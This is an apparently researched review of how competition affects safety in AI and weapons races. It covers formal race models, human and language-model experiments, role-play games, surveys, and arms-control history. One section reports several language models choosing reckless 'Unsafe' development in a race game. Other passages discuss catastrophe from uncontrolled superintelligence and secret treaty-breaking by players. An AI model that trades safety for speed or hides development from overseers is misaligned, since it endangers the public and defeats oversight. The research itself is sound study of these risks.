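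Complete ignorance may seem an odd baseline, since a defence ministry will usually know something about its own programmes. Armstrong and colleagues reply that AI developers know their resources but not how hard the problem is, so they are effectively ignorant of their own capability. A government deciding whether to disclose, though, needs to compare private with public knowledge, and either can be safer even in the original model. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if each also knows the other's. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend more sharing where enmity and µ are low, and more secrecy where either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

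Luck weakens the case for secrecy further. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states competing for a dangerous military technology. In their model, a higher score improves a state's odds but does not guarantee victory. The size of the improvement depends on a quantity they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.3 higher, after deducting for its precautions, wins 57 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 95 per cent of the time at 10.

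Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high, so public knowledge is otherwise safer than private knowledge. The researchers expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, because developers know what their effort will produce. If so, disclosing progress on a routine upgrade could be riskier than disclosing progress on something new, although an upgrade is usually a smaller prize.

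The American atomic bomb project shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can drive a race even when one state is far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a conclusion almost opposite to Armstrong and colleagues'. It models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger until the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid the danger by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety research.

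A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Whether the firms race depends on how these rates compare with the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth from racing outweighs the danger even when both firms race. Pacing cannot last.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, even a firm whose rival always races would do better to slow down for a while. Racing at full speed in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.
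- Between these values, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects from the other.

In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1, and chose an effective hazard of 0.9. If the firms start level, with safety research keeping up, each does about 16 per cent better when both pace than when both race. But a firm with a small lead that slowed down while its rival kept racing would do about 1.5 per cent worse than if it had raced from the start, and that loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

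Fudenberg and Koh then assumed that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its model, after a fixed delay. This lets a firm cheat on pacing and build a lead before its rival notices. If safety research advances at half of full speed and the delay is six months, the cheating firm gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress. At intermediate risk, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. At low risk it fails and at high risk it survives, whatever the delay, so transparency makes a difference only at intermediate risk. Even there, both firms may keep racing, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every delay.

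The result reverses when rivals can respond to each other. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety once, so it can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep choosing, so a firm that can see its rival's progress can slow down as long as the rival does and speed up if the rival cheats. The threat of speeding up can deter cheating.

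The models also differ in what information is hidden. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable they were at the start, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn what the other has been doing since. A single announcement that two states are almost equally capable could therefore make both more reckless, while regular evidence that each is keeping to an agreed pace could restrain them. Most military programmes are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model because they last for years and give a rival time to respond. A government that expects one breakthrough to settle the contest is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which each team chooses only once.

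### The prize and the ignored hazard

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to measure why competitors go as fast as they do. Gan modelled three companies passing through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any of the three would destroy what all of them stand to gain.

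Two forces make the companies go faster than they would under a rule that bound them all. First, they compete for commercial leadership, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. In Gan's main case, a company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all are level. Second, each company considers only the part of the hazard it creates that falls on itself, which is a third when there are three companies, and ignores the rest.

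Gan expresses these forces as a hurdle, the reduction in hazard that would persuade a company to delay for one more month. Hazard here means the monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the whole period. Under a common rule, the hurdle is 0.25 per cent, which reflects only impatience. For a racing company, it is 8.3 per cent, because ignoring the hazard to others adds 0.5 percentage points and the contest for the prize adds 7.5.

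The racing companies spend half their computing power on research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. The common rule that maximises their joint payoff would require them to cut research to 0.06 per cent of their computing power. They would then finish in 69 months, and the probability would fall to 6 per cent. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, the probability would still be 47 per cent.

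Gan's inputs come from a scenario and are not estimates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies in a worked example. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The 69 months is the model's result and changes with these inputs. If racing companies need 36 months instead of 18, the common rule takes 84 months. If they need less than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the race he assumed.

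It is also uncertain how much of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule is due to the prize. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap, but removing it after correcting for the ignored hazard closes only 39 per cent. The order matters because a company that counts a third of the hazard in effect triples the weight it gives to every private benefit of speed, including the prize. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent.

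Restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. If one company cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. This result supports a binding agreement more strongly than it supports racing, because one company's restraint still lowers the risk and most of the possible benefit comes from binding the others. Officials who reject one-sided restraint could still cite it.

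Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concluded that the accord would not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. Audits might push companies to do more safety research, but in the model the companies would respond by racing faster. If every company raised the safety share of its computing power from 5 to 25 per cent, capability research would rise from 50 to 75 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under a common rule with the same safety share.

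The claim about speed follows almost directly from Gan's assumption that audits under the Accord cannot delay an AI model's release. Audits that could delay a release would have some effect on speed. The figures for safety research are more informative, and suggest that companies may use part of any gain in safety to go faster.

Complete openness would work much better in Gan's model. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have a reason to slow to the pace set by the common rule. This goes further than the disclosure that Armstrong and colleagues or Fudenberg and Koh studied, because companies would give away the capability, not just information about it. Gan notes that foreign rivals, which his model leaves out, would also get the findings. A defence ministry would probably reject the idea for that reason alone.

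### Models of rival states

American officials often treat a lead over China as a source of safety. This is correct in the two-team race, where a larger lead lets the leader take more care. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that the effect of a lead on safety depends on the rival. It models states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they have learned to make it safer. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, a lead keeps both sides safer because the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

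If the states are highly hostile and the laggard is not far behind, the laggard will cut corners in the hope of gaining an advantage. The shared risk falls if it catches up, so keeping a capable and hostile rival just behind could be more dangerous than letting it catch up. Open Chinese models are reportedly a few months behind the best American ones, which is roughly that kind of gap, although commercial models may be a poor guide to the capabilities of the armed forces that use them.

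Stafford and colleagues also found that when states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, safety research can make those technologies more tempting to use. The extra use can cancel some or all of the safety gain, or even reverse it. In Gan's model, companies similarly respond to better safety by racing faster.

A leader and a laggard might instead make a pact like the one in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing because each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. But when technological pre-eminence is very valuable, whether the two can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

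*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines whether a state might stop racing out of pure self-interest. It models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The main variable is C, the loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe victory worth 1. Pausing becomes attractive because the model allows a disaster to be worse than a rival's victory at maximum enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues' model does not.

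For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt that the technology is possible, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for C. Each state races even if the other pauses when C is below about 1.6, and pauses even if the other races when C is above about 8.9. Between the thresholds, each state wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on trust. If the loser keeps some of the benefits, so that the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

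A lead changes the two states' incentives in opposite directions. A state that is slightly ahead (by 0.1 on the model's scale) will match its rival's pause once C exceeds about 0.4, but the laggard will do so only once C exceeds about 2.8. A mutual pause is harder to reach than between equals because the laggard has more to gain by cheating. With a lead of 0.3, the leader would pause even if the laggard kept racing, which the laggard would do unless C exceeded about 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

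Nobody has measured C, and governments' decisions depend on what they believe it to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This evidence shows concern among scientists and the public and a modest official response, but not that any government considers losing control worse than losing to a rival. Hegseth's order of January 2026, which treated delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", suggests that at least one important ministry did not. The model also leaves out the problem of verification, which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge could make a pause impractical even if both states wanted one.

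### What carries over to armed forces

These models assume that a disaster hurts the competitors more or less equally, which is often untrue for weapons. A drone that crashes on launch, for example, hurts only the side that launched it. The assumption is reasonable for an engineered pathogen, an uncontrollable superintelligence, or a warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for incoming missiles and starts a nuclear war.

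Armstrong and colleagues did not examine private failures, but their method extends to them. Suppose, with the same lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, that a failed system ruins only its owner and leaves the rival with half the value of a victory. If the leader's safety is s, staying behind is now worth 0.5(1 − s) to the laggard, while overtaking is still worth just under s − 0.3. Because the laggard can benefit from the leader's failure, it has less reason to overtake. The leader can therefore raise its safety to 0.53 before the laggard overtakes, and the risk of failure falls from 70 to 47 per cent.

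This gives some support to the view that competition rewards reliable weapons, though rivalry still leaves the leader well short of complete safety. The predicted outcome is much worse if the failure kills civilians in a third country and neither government counts their deaths as a loss. Precautions would then slow both sides down and benefit neither, so both would drop them. Any restraint would have to come from something outside the model, such as law, military discipline or pressure from allies.

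Another assumption is that safety always reduces performance, which is why Armstrong and colleagues subtract s from c. This is true of some military precautions. A commander who requires a second officer to confirm each target will strike fewer targets in an hour. But a test that finds a faulty guidance system improves both safety and performance, and an armed force that skips it may lose the weapon and fall behind in the race. The decision to skip such a test needs a different explanation, such as a deadline or a manager who underestimates the chance of failure.

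Competition in military AI also has no end point. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the competition ends when somebody builds the AI, and the loser's system never matters. Armed forces on both sides will go on fielding many systems of different quality, and the side that is behind can still cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model to allow for this and found that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more relative to the winner's, because safety is then a public good. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival.

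States are not single decision-makers either. Roussel and colleagues note that a ruling party facing an election may make short-term choices that conflict with the country's long-term interest. Project leaders may do the same if their ministry judges them on how quickly they deploy. An analyst who models the race as one between two rational states would wrongly attribute the project leaders' haste to the foreign rival.

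Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Their mechanism depends on each side detecting a breach of mutual restraint in time to respond. When a company sells an AI system, it reveals roughly what the system can do, which ends the detection delay in their model. An armed force may keep a system secret for years after fielding it, and a software update can change what a weapon does without changing anything visible in satellite images. The delay could then be too long for restraint to survive, even if both governments would prefer restraint to racing.

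## Experiments with people and language models

### A race game with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved when they played an online race for small sums of money, similar to the races in the formal models.

Each participant represented a company racing against one other participant's company. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Each round also paid a small amount, which was higher for Unsafe (2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against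 an Unsafe one) than for Safe (1 and 0.6 points respectively).

At the end of the race, a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 per cent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. If the maximum was 60 per cent, for example, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. Tied companies faced the same risk, but a company that finished behind faced none.

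Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give these expected earnings, in points, for a company that makes the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, a company restricted to these two strategies does best by matching its rival, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other, as it does in the middle range of Roussel and colleagues' model. Real players could also switch between Safe and Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe on the first move and Safe from then on would beat an always-Safe rival by half a step, at fairly low risk.

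The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would influence how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels of risk, even though two companies that always chose Unsafe could expect 27 points each at the lower level and only 7 at the higher one. Players' choice of gamble did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

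The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, because players had not behaved as the original model predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time. However, the researchers recruited them after the others, and 69 per cent were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference in how often players chose Unsafe was not statistically significant in a regression that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics and allowed for the pairing of players.

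Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. These results are exploratory, so they are more likely to be due to chance than a confirmed prediction would be. The clearest pattern was that players followed their opponents. In the fullest regression, players were more likely to choose Unsafe in the round after their opponent did (coefficient 0.607, odds ratio about 1.8). A player with an even chance of choosing Unsafe after an opponent's Safe move would have a 65 per cent chance after an Unsafe one.

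The size of this effect depends on the method. The researchers had also registered a statistical model that accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. In that model, the effect has a coefficient of 0.282 (an odds ratio of about 1.3) and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both players favoured Unsafe from the start.

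The paper's title emphasises falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker. In the fullest regression, a player who was one step behind had about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe than one who was level, if both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice. A simpler regression gave the opposite estimate, that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Choosing Unsafe also helps a player get ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of leading from a player's existing tendency to choose Unsafe.

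The researchers also built a simulation to explain the results. Some simulated players always made the same choice, while others opened with Safe or Unsafe and then copied their opponent. Strategies with higher earnings became more common. When earnings strongly determined which strategies spread, Unsafe play fell almost to zero at the highest risk, which did not happen among people. In the version that best fitted people's choices, earnings had less influence and players switched strategies at random more often. That version reproduces the averages, but with so much randomness it is only modest evidence of why people chose as they did.

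The main limitation for the safety claim is that every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the penalty for haste but not the competition, so they cannot say whether people would have been more careful without competition. Testing this would require a group that raced alone, or one that received no prize for finishing first.

The risk also fell only on the player who took it, so the game is more like a weapon failing in its owner's hands than the shared disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model. People might take more care if their haste could ruin others, or less if others would share the loss.

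Players could see their rival's moves, progress and accumulated risk after every round, but defence ministries cannot count on having such information. The researchers suggest that transparency and monitoring could reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour, but they did not vary what players could see. If players do copy their opponents, seeing a rival's moves could lead them to rush as easily as to hold back.

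### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human players. Each model played against copies of itself at all three levels of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study, so it is not an independent check on their work.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose it about as often, at 54 per cent, but the older GPT-5-nano chose it only 17 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 also chose it less often than people did, at 22 and 33 per cent. Three of Google's Gemini models chose it more often, at 73 to 83 per cent.

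Some models responded to the penalty much more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 72 per cent of the time when it was 60 per cent, and 54 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 went from almost always choosing Unsafe at low risk to almost never choosing it at high risk. GPT-5-nano hardly changed, choosing Unsafe between 12 and 15 per cent of the time.

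A model can also match the human average while playing quite differently. Pham and colleagues tested which facts about the race best predicted a player's next choice. The opponent's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people but only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, the model with the most human-like average. Even for people, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. People also varied more. The researchers used software to sort the sequences of moves into eleven groups, and people appeared in all of them, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

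Adding competitors did not steadily increase Unsafe play. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time in races with three, four and five companies respectively, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84 to 87 per cent of the time. The researchers could not isolate the effect of more competition because they ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and the payments in each round also changed with the number of companies.

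The prompt's wording had a much larger effect. The researchers added a description of the company executive's appetite for risk. Changing it from the most cautious version to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relationship with how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older, small model that was not one of the seven. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. The seven models may have understood more, but until they take the same test, their choices are doubtful evidence of deliberate strategy.

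Even if a model understood the game perfectly, we could learn little about governments from its choices. A defence ministry makes decisions through budgets, laws, careers and arguments between offices, none of which the models faced. The researchers could turn a cautious player into a reckless one by rewriting the description of an executive, so a model's choices may reflect the prompt more than the pressures of a race. The models may also repeat arguments about arms races from their training data. Their behaviour would matter more directly if a government asked a model for advice on how fast to develop a weapon, but a useful test would need to use that model with the government's actual instructions. Wargames that measure how readily language models escalate a conflict address a different question, because the models choose how to conduct a crisis or war rather than how carefully to develop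 a technology.

### Role-playing games

People playing governments and companies in a game can negotiate, lie and change their minds in ways they can't when they only choose between two buttons. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the race to advanced AI, between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

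Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, divided into four teams that represented two states and two technology companies. In each turn, a team could take up to two policy actions of its own and decide how to spend its research effort, without knowing what the other teams were doing. It could keep either decision secret. A facilitator then decided what happened. If a team built the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll helped determine whether the AI was safe.

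The facilitators report that technology companies almost always raced when all research was public. The companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it a lower priority in their own research. The racing seems to contradict Gan's model, in which complete openness slows companies down. Both could be right, since players who reveal what they are researching do not necessarily share the results.

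Teams found it hard to reach agreements and even harder to trust them. In the paper's example of deception, Microsoft's players sign a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research is complete, then secretly keep advancing it. When states negotiated late in the game, under time pressure, they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both sides, and some of the agreements they did reach ended in cyber or military conflict. The side losing the race often used force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. American companies and political leaders also clashed over the use of AI in autonomous weapons, but settled their differences through deals over policy or resources.

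All this evidence comes from observing structured role play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not run matching games without rivals, so they cannot show that competition caused the players to neglect safety. They also describe how common a behaviour was mostly with words such as "often" and "usually".

The game's design also explains some of what happened. Its designers wanted to simulate a race and raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. They wrote the rules so that companies would get ahead of any government that did not act early. Government policy therefore lagged behind partly because of the rules.

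The same three people helped to design the game, ruled on players' moves, and later interpreted what happened. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions and relied partly on memory for the rest. At least 39 sessions included players who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance, and these players may have arrived expecting a race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The sessions are more useful for identifying how an agreement might fail, for instance through secret research, than for estimating how likely it is to fail.

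### Surveys on support for autonomous weapons

Rivalry could also weaken restraint through public opinion, if people who would otherwise object to a weapon accept it because an adversary is building one. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, examined this possibility in a survey experiment published in 2016. He gave some Americans extra information about autonomous weapons and compared their answers with those of people who had received none.

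*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the student newspaper *The Colgate Maroon-News*, reports a lecture in which Horowitz said that people's moral qualms went away once adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology. The article gives no figures. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) makes the more cautious claim that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary.

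Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, criticised the experiment in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Her own 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed such weapons. In Horowitz's survey, 48 per cent of respondents given no extra information opposed them and 38 per cent favoured them. Carpenter pointed out that half of respondents remained opposed even in a scenario that presented the weapons as necessary and effective. That scenario was about protecting American troops, not about other countries developing the weapons, but the result suggests that moral objections are more durable than Horowitz's remark in the lecture implies.

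Carpenter objected mainly that Horowitz tested only scenarios that favoured the weapons and did not ask how people would react if the weapons malfunctioned or killed civilians. She argued that he had therefore measured when people would set aside their moral beliefs for practical reasons, rather than what those beliefs were. The distinction mattered because Human Rights Watch had based part of its case for banning the weapons on the Martens Clause, a provision of international law that refers to the "dictates of the public conscience".

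Horowitz replied that he had told some respondents that autonomous weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He had left out a scenario in which they were worse, because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them to begin with. He also argued that most people know little about autonomous weapons and base their opinions on how political leaders present the issue.

Carpenter's objection is strong if the aim is to measure the public conscience, but weaker if it is to learn how rivalry affects support, because officials do tell the public that adversaries are building these weapons. Even so, the experiment reproduces only one side of a political debate. In a fuller version, researchers would tell some people that the adversary had offered to accept a ban, and others that the weapons had killed civilians by mistake. They would also ask about safety directly, since someone who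 wants autonomous weapons because China is building them may still want them thoroughly tested.

People who favour the weapons sometimes mention rivalry without prompting. Good Authority reports that supporters in a survey of Americans said they wanted to protect the country's troops from harm and its security from robot arms races. Such answers show that people find the argument persuasive, or at least acceptable to repeat, but they don't show that it changed anyone's mind.

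A later survey experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion*, tested how concerns about accidents, responsibility for mistakes and the indignity of being killed by a machine affect public attitudes. Carpenter had wanted Horowitz to test some of these drawbacks. The experiment did not vary foreign development, so it did not retest Horowitz's finding about adversaries.

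## The historical record of arms control and weapons safety

Governments that negotiated over battleships, missiles and biological weapons had far more at stake than players in the race game, who stood to lose a few pounds. Many of those governments' internal papers are now public, and they help explain why rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons and how rivalry has affected the safety of the weapons they keep.

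### Why inspection can prevent a deal

Rivals should find arms control attractive, because a deal could leave their relative strength unchanged and save both of them money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such deals are uncommon because of a transparency-security trade-off. A state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors also learn things that would help in an attack. Coe and Vaynman therefore consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete.

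Their model has two states in a dispute. B can arm, and A can tolerate this, build up its own forces or attack. Without a deal, B arms because greater strength would win it better terms. Under a deal, B stays unarmed and A offers better terms than B could otherwise get, which saves the costs of arming and fighting. The deal lasts only if monitoring meets two requirements.

One is that B must expect to lose by cheating. Each attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. A success becomes public at once, but a failed attempt stays secret unless A detects it, with probability τ. S is the total that the two sides save by having a deal, and G is what B gains from being newly armed rather than caught and punished. A deal can deter cheating if

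δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k,

where δ, which is less than 1, reflects the lower value of future gains. The left side is the most that B can lose, weighted by the chance that its cheating comes to light. The right side is the expected gain from trying. Suppose that δ is 0.9, λ and k are both 0.1, S is 0.53 and G is 3. A must then detect at least 28 per cent of failed attempts. If G rises to 4, because the weapon would shift power further, A must detect 49 per cent.

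If A's satellites and spies can provide enough monitoring on their own to deter B from cheating, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise B has to open its territory, and what A learns must not help it so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. Monitoring therefore has a maximum level as well as the minimum needed to deter cheating. If the minimum is 50 per cent and the maximum is 70, any level in between will work. If the maximum is instead 30, no level will work, and the states arm or go to war even though a deal could have left both better off.

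Coe and Vaynman also show that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, even if one state could build a decisive weapon quickly and the other could respond only slowly. Perfect monitoring would leave neither side militarily worse off than it would be without a deal. Rapid weapons development would therefore not by itself rule out arms control. But the result depends on their assumption that a state can make its arming fully visible at little cost, which is more plausible for a missile factory than for a computer program.

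### Iraq, the interwar navies and the superpowers

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed international inspectors, and senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect himself. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the obstruction took place at such sites, and in captured recordings his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

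This is good evidence that the trade-off was severe. It gives less support to Coe and Vaynman's further claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. The covert campaign that made inspections dangerous also suggests that some in Washington wanted Saddam removed whatever he disclosed.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships in treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report any serious cheating. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships. The powers reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a conscript who returned to civilian life was still a trained soldier.

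Inspectors could have told the difference, as the Allies had shown by supervising Germany's disarmament after 1918. Britain refused to accept inspectors at home because its military stocks had run dangerously low. It worried partly that France, a friendly country it had promised to defend against Germany, might realise how little it could rely on that promise. A state may therefore refuse transparency towards a rival to hide its weakness from a friendly country. Coe and Vaynman also considered whether governments had simply tried to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Delegates argued over which weapons were offensive, but the documents contain little evidence that this decided the outcome.

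In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers and admit inspectors. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept Soviet inspectors. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers and required no inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to reconnaissance satellites, which let each side count the other's silos and submarines. But the Soviet Union had also been behind in 1964, when a freeze would have locked in its disadvantage. By 1972 it had largely caught up, so comparing the two cases cannot show whether the satellites or the narrower gap mattered more.

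Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* has stronger evidence on the INF Treaty of 1987, because it records how both governments reconsidered what inspectors would see. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whose mobile launchers were hard to track by satellite. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit American plants, including those that worked on stealth technology. Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal, according to the paper's online appendix.

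The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring of one production site on each side. The Soviet site made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20, so American engineers devised a scanner that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the canister. Soviet leaders came to suspect that military secrecy was protecting their generals from embarrassment more than the country from attack. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the politicians overruled the head of the general staff, who objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe.

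The trade-off can therefore ease without any change to the weapon, either because engineers build a more selective instrument or because leaders change their minds about what they need to hide. But the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also wanted a deal, and a different leader might have rejected the same scanner.

Coe and Vaynman chose their three settings because they differed in period, weapons and type of state. This variety supports their claim that the trade-off can block agreements in many circumstances. It does not establish how often this happens, because they did not sample from all rivalries and left out cases in which nobody proposed a limit. They calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries, but this figure does not show how much of that spending the trade-off caused. They also rely on what officials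 wrote and said, and a government that dislikes a limit for other reasons can cite spying as its objection. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse.

Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, gives another reason why deals are rare. Leaders may see little harm in having no agreement, or fear that a rival will take their eagerness as willingness to make concessions. He notes that the danger did not become vivid in the Cold War until the Cuban Missile Crisis. If he is right about today's governments, a better inspection method would not be enough to get them to negotiate.

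Rivals have reached arms control agreements without first trusting each other. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty while relations were tense and the Soviet Union was violating two earlier agreements. Even if competition leads a state to break one agreement, the next may still have value.

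### Which technologies states can limit

Almost every military technology has some civilian use, yet states have limited some of these technologies and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two variables. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what a technology looks like, how developers make it, where armed forces deploy it and how quickly someone could convert it from one use to the other. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they will see more secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration is high.

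Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects (2 cases), such as intercontinental missiles since 1970 | Limits possible if inspections protect other secrets (16 cases), such as warships and artillery |
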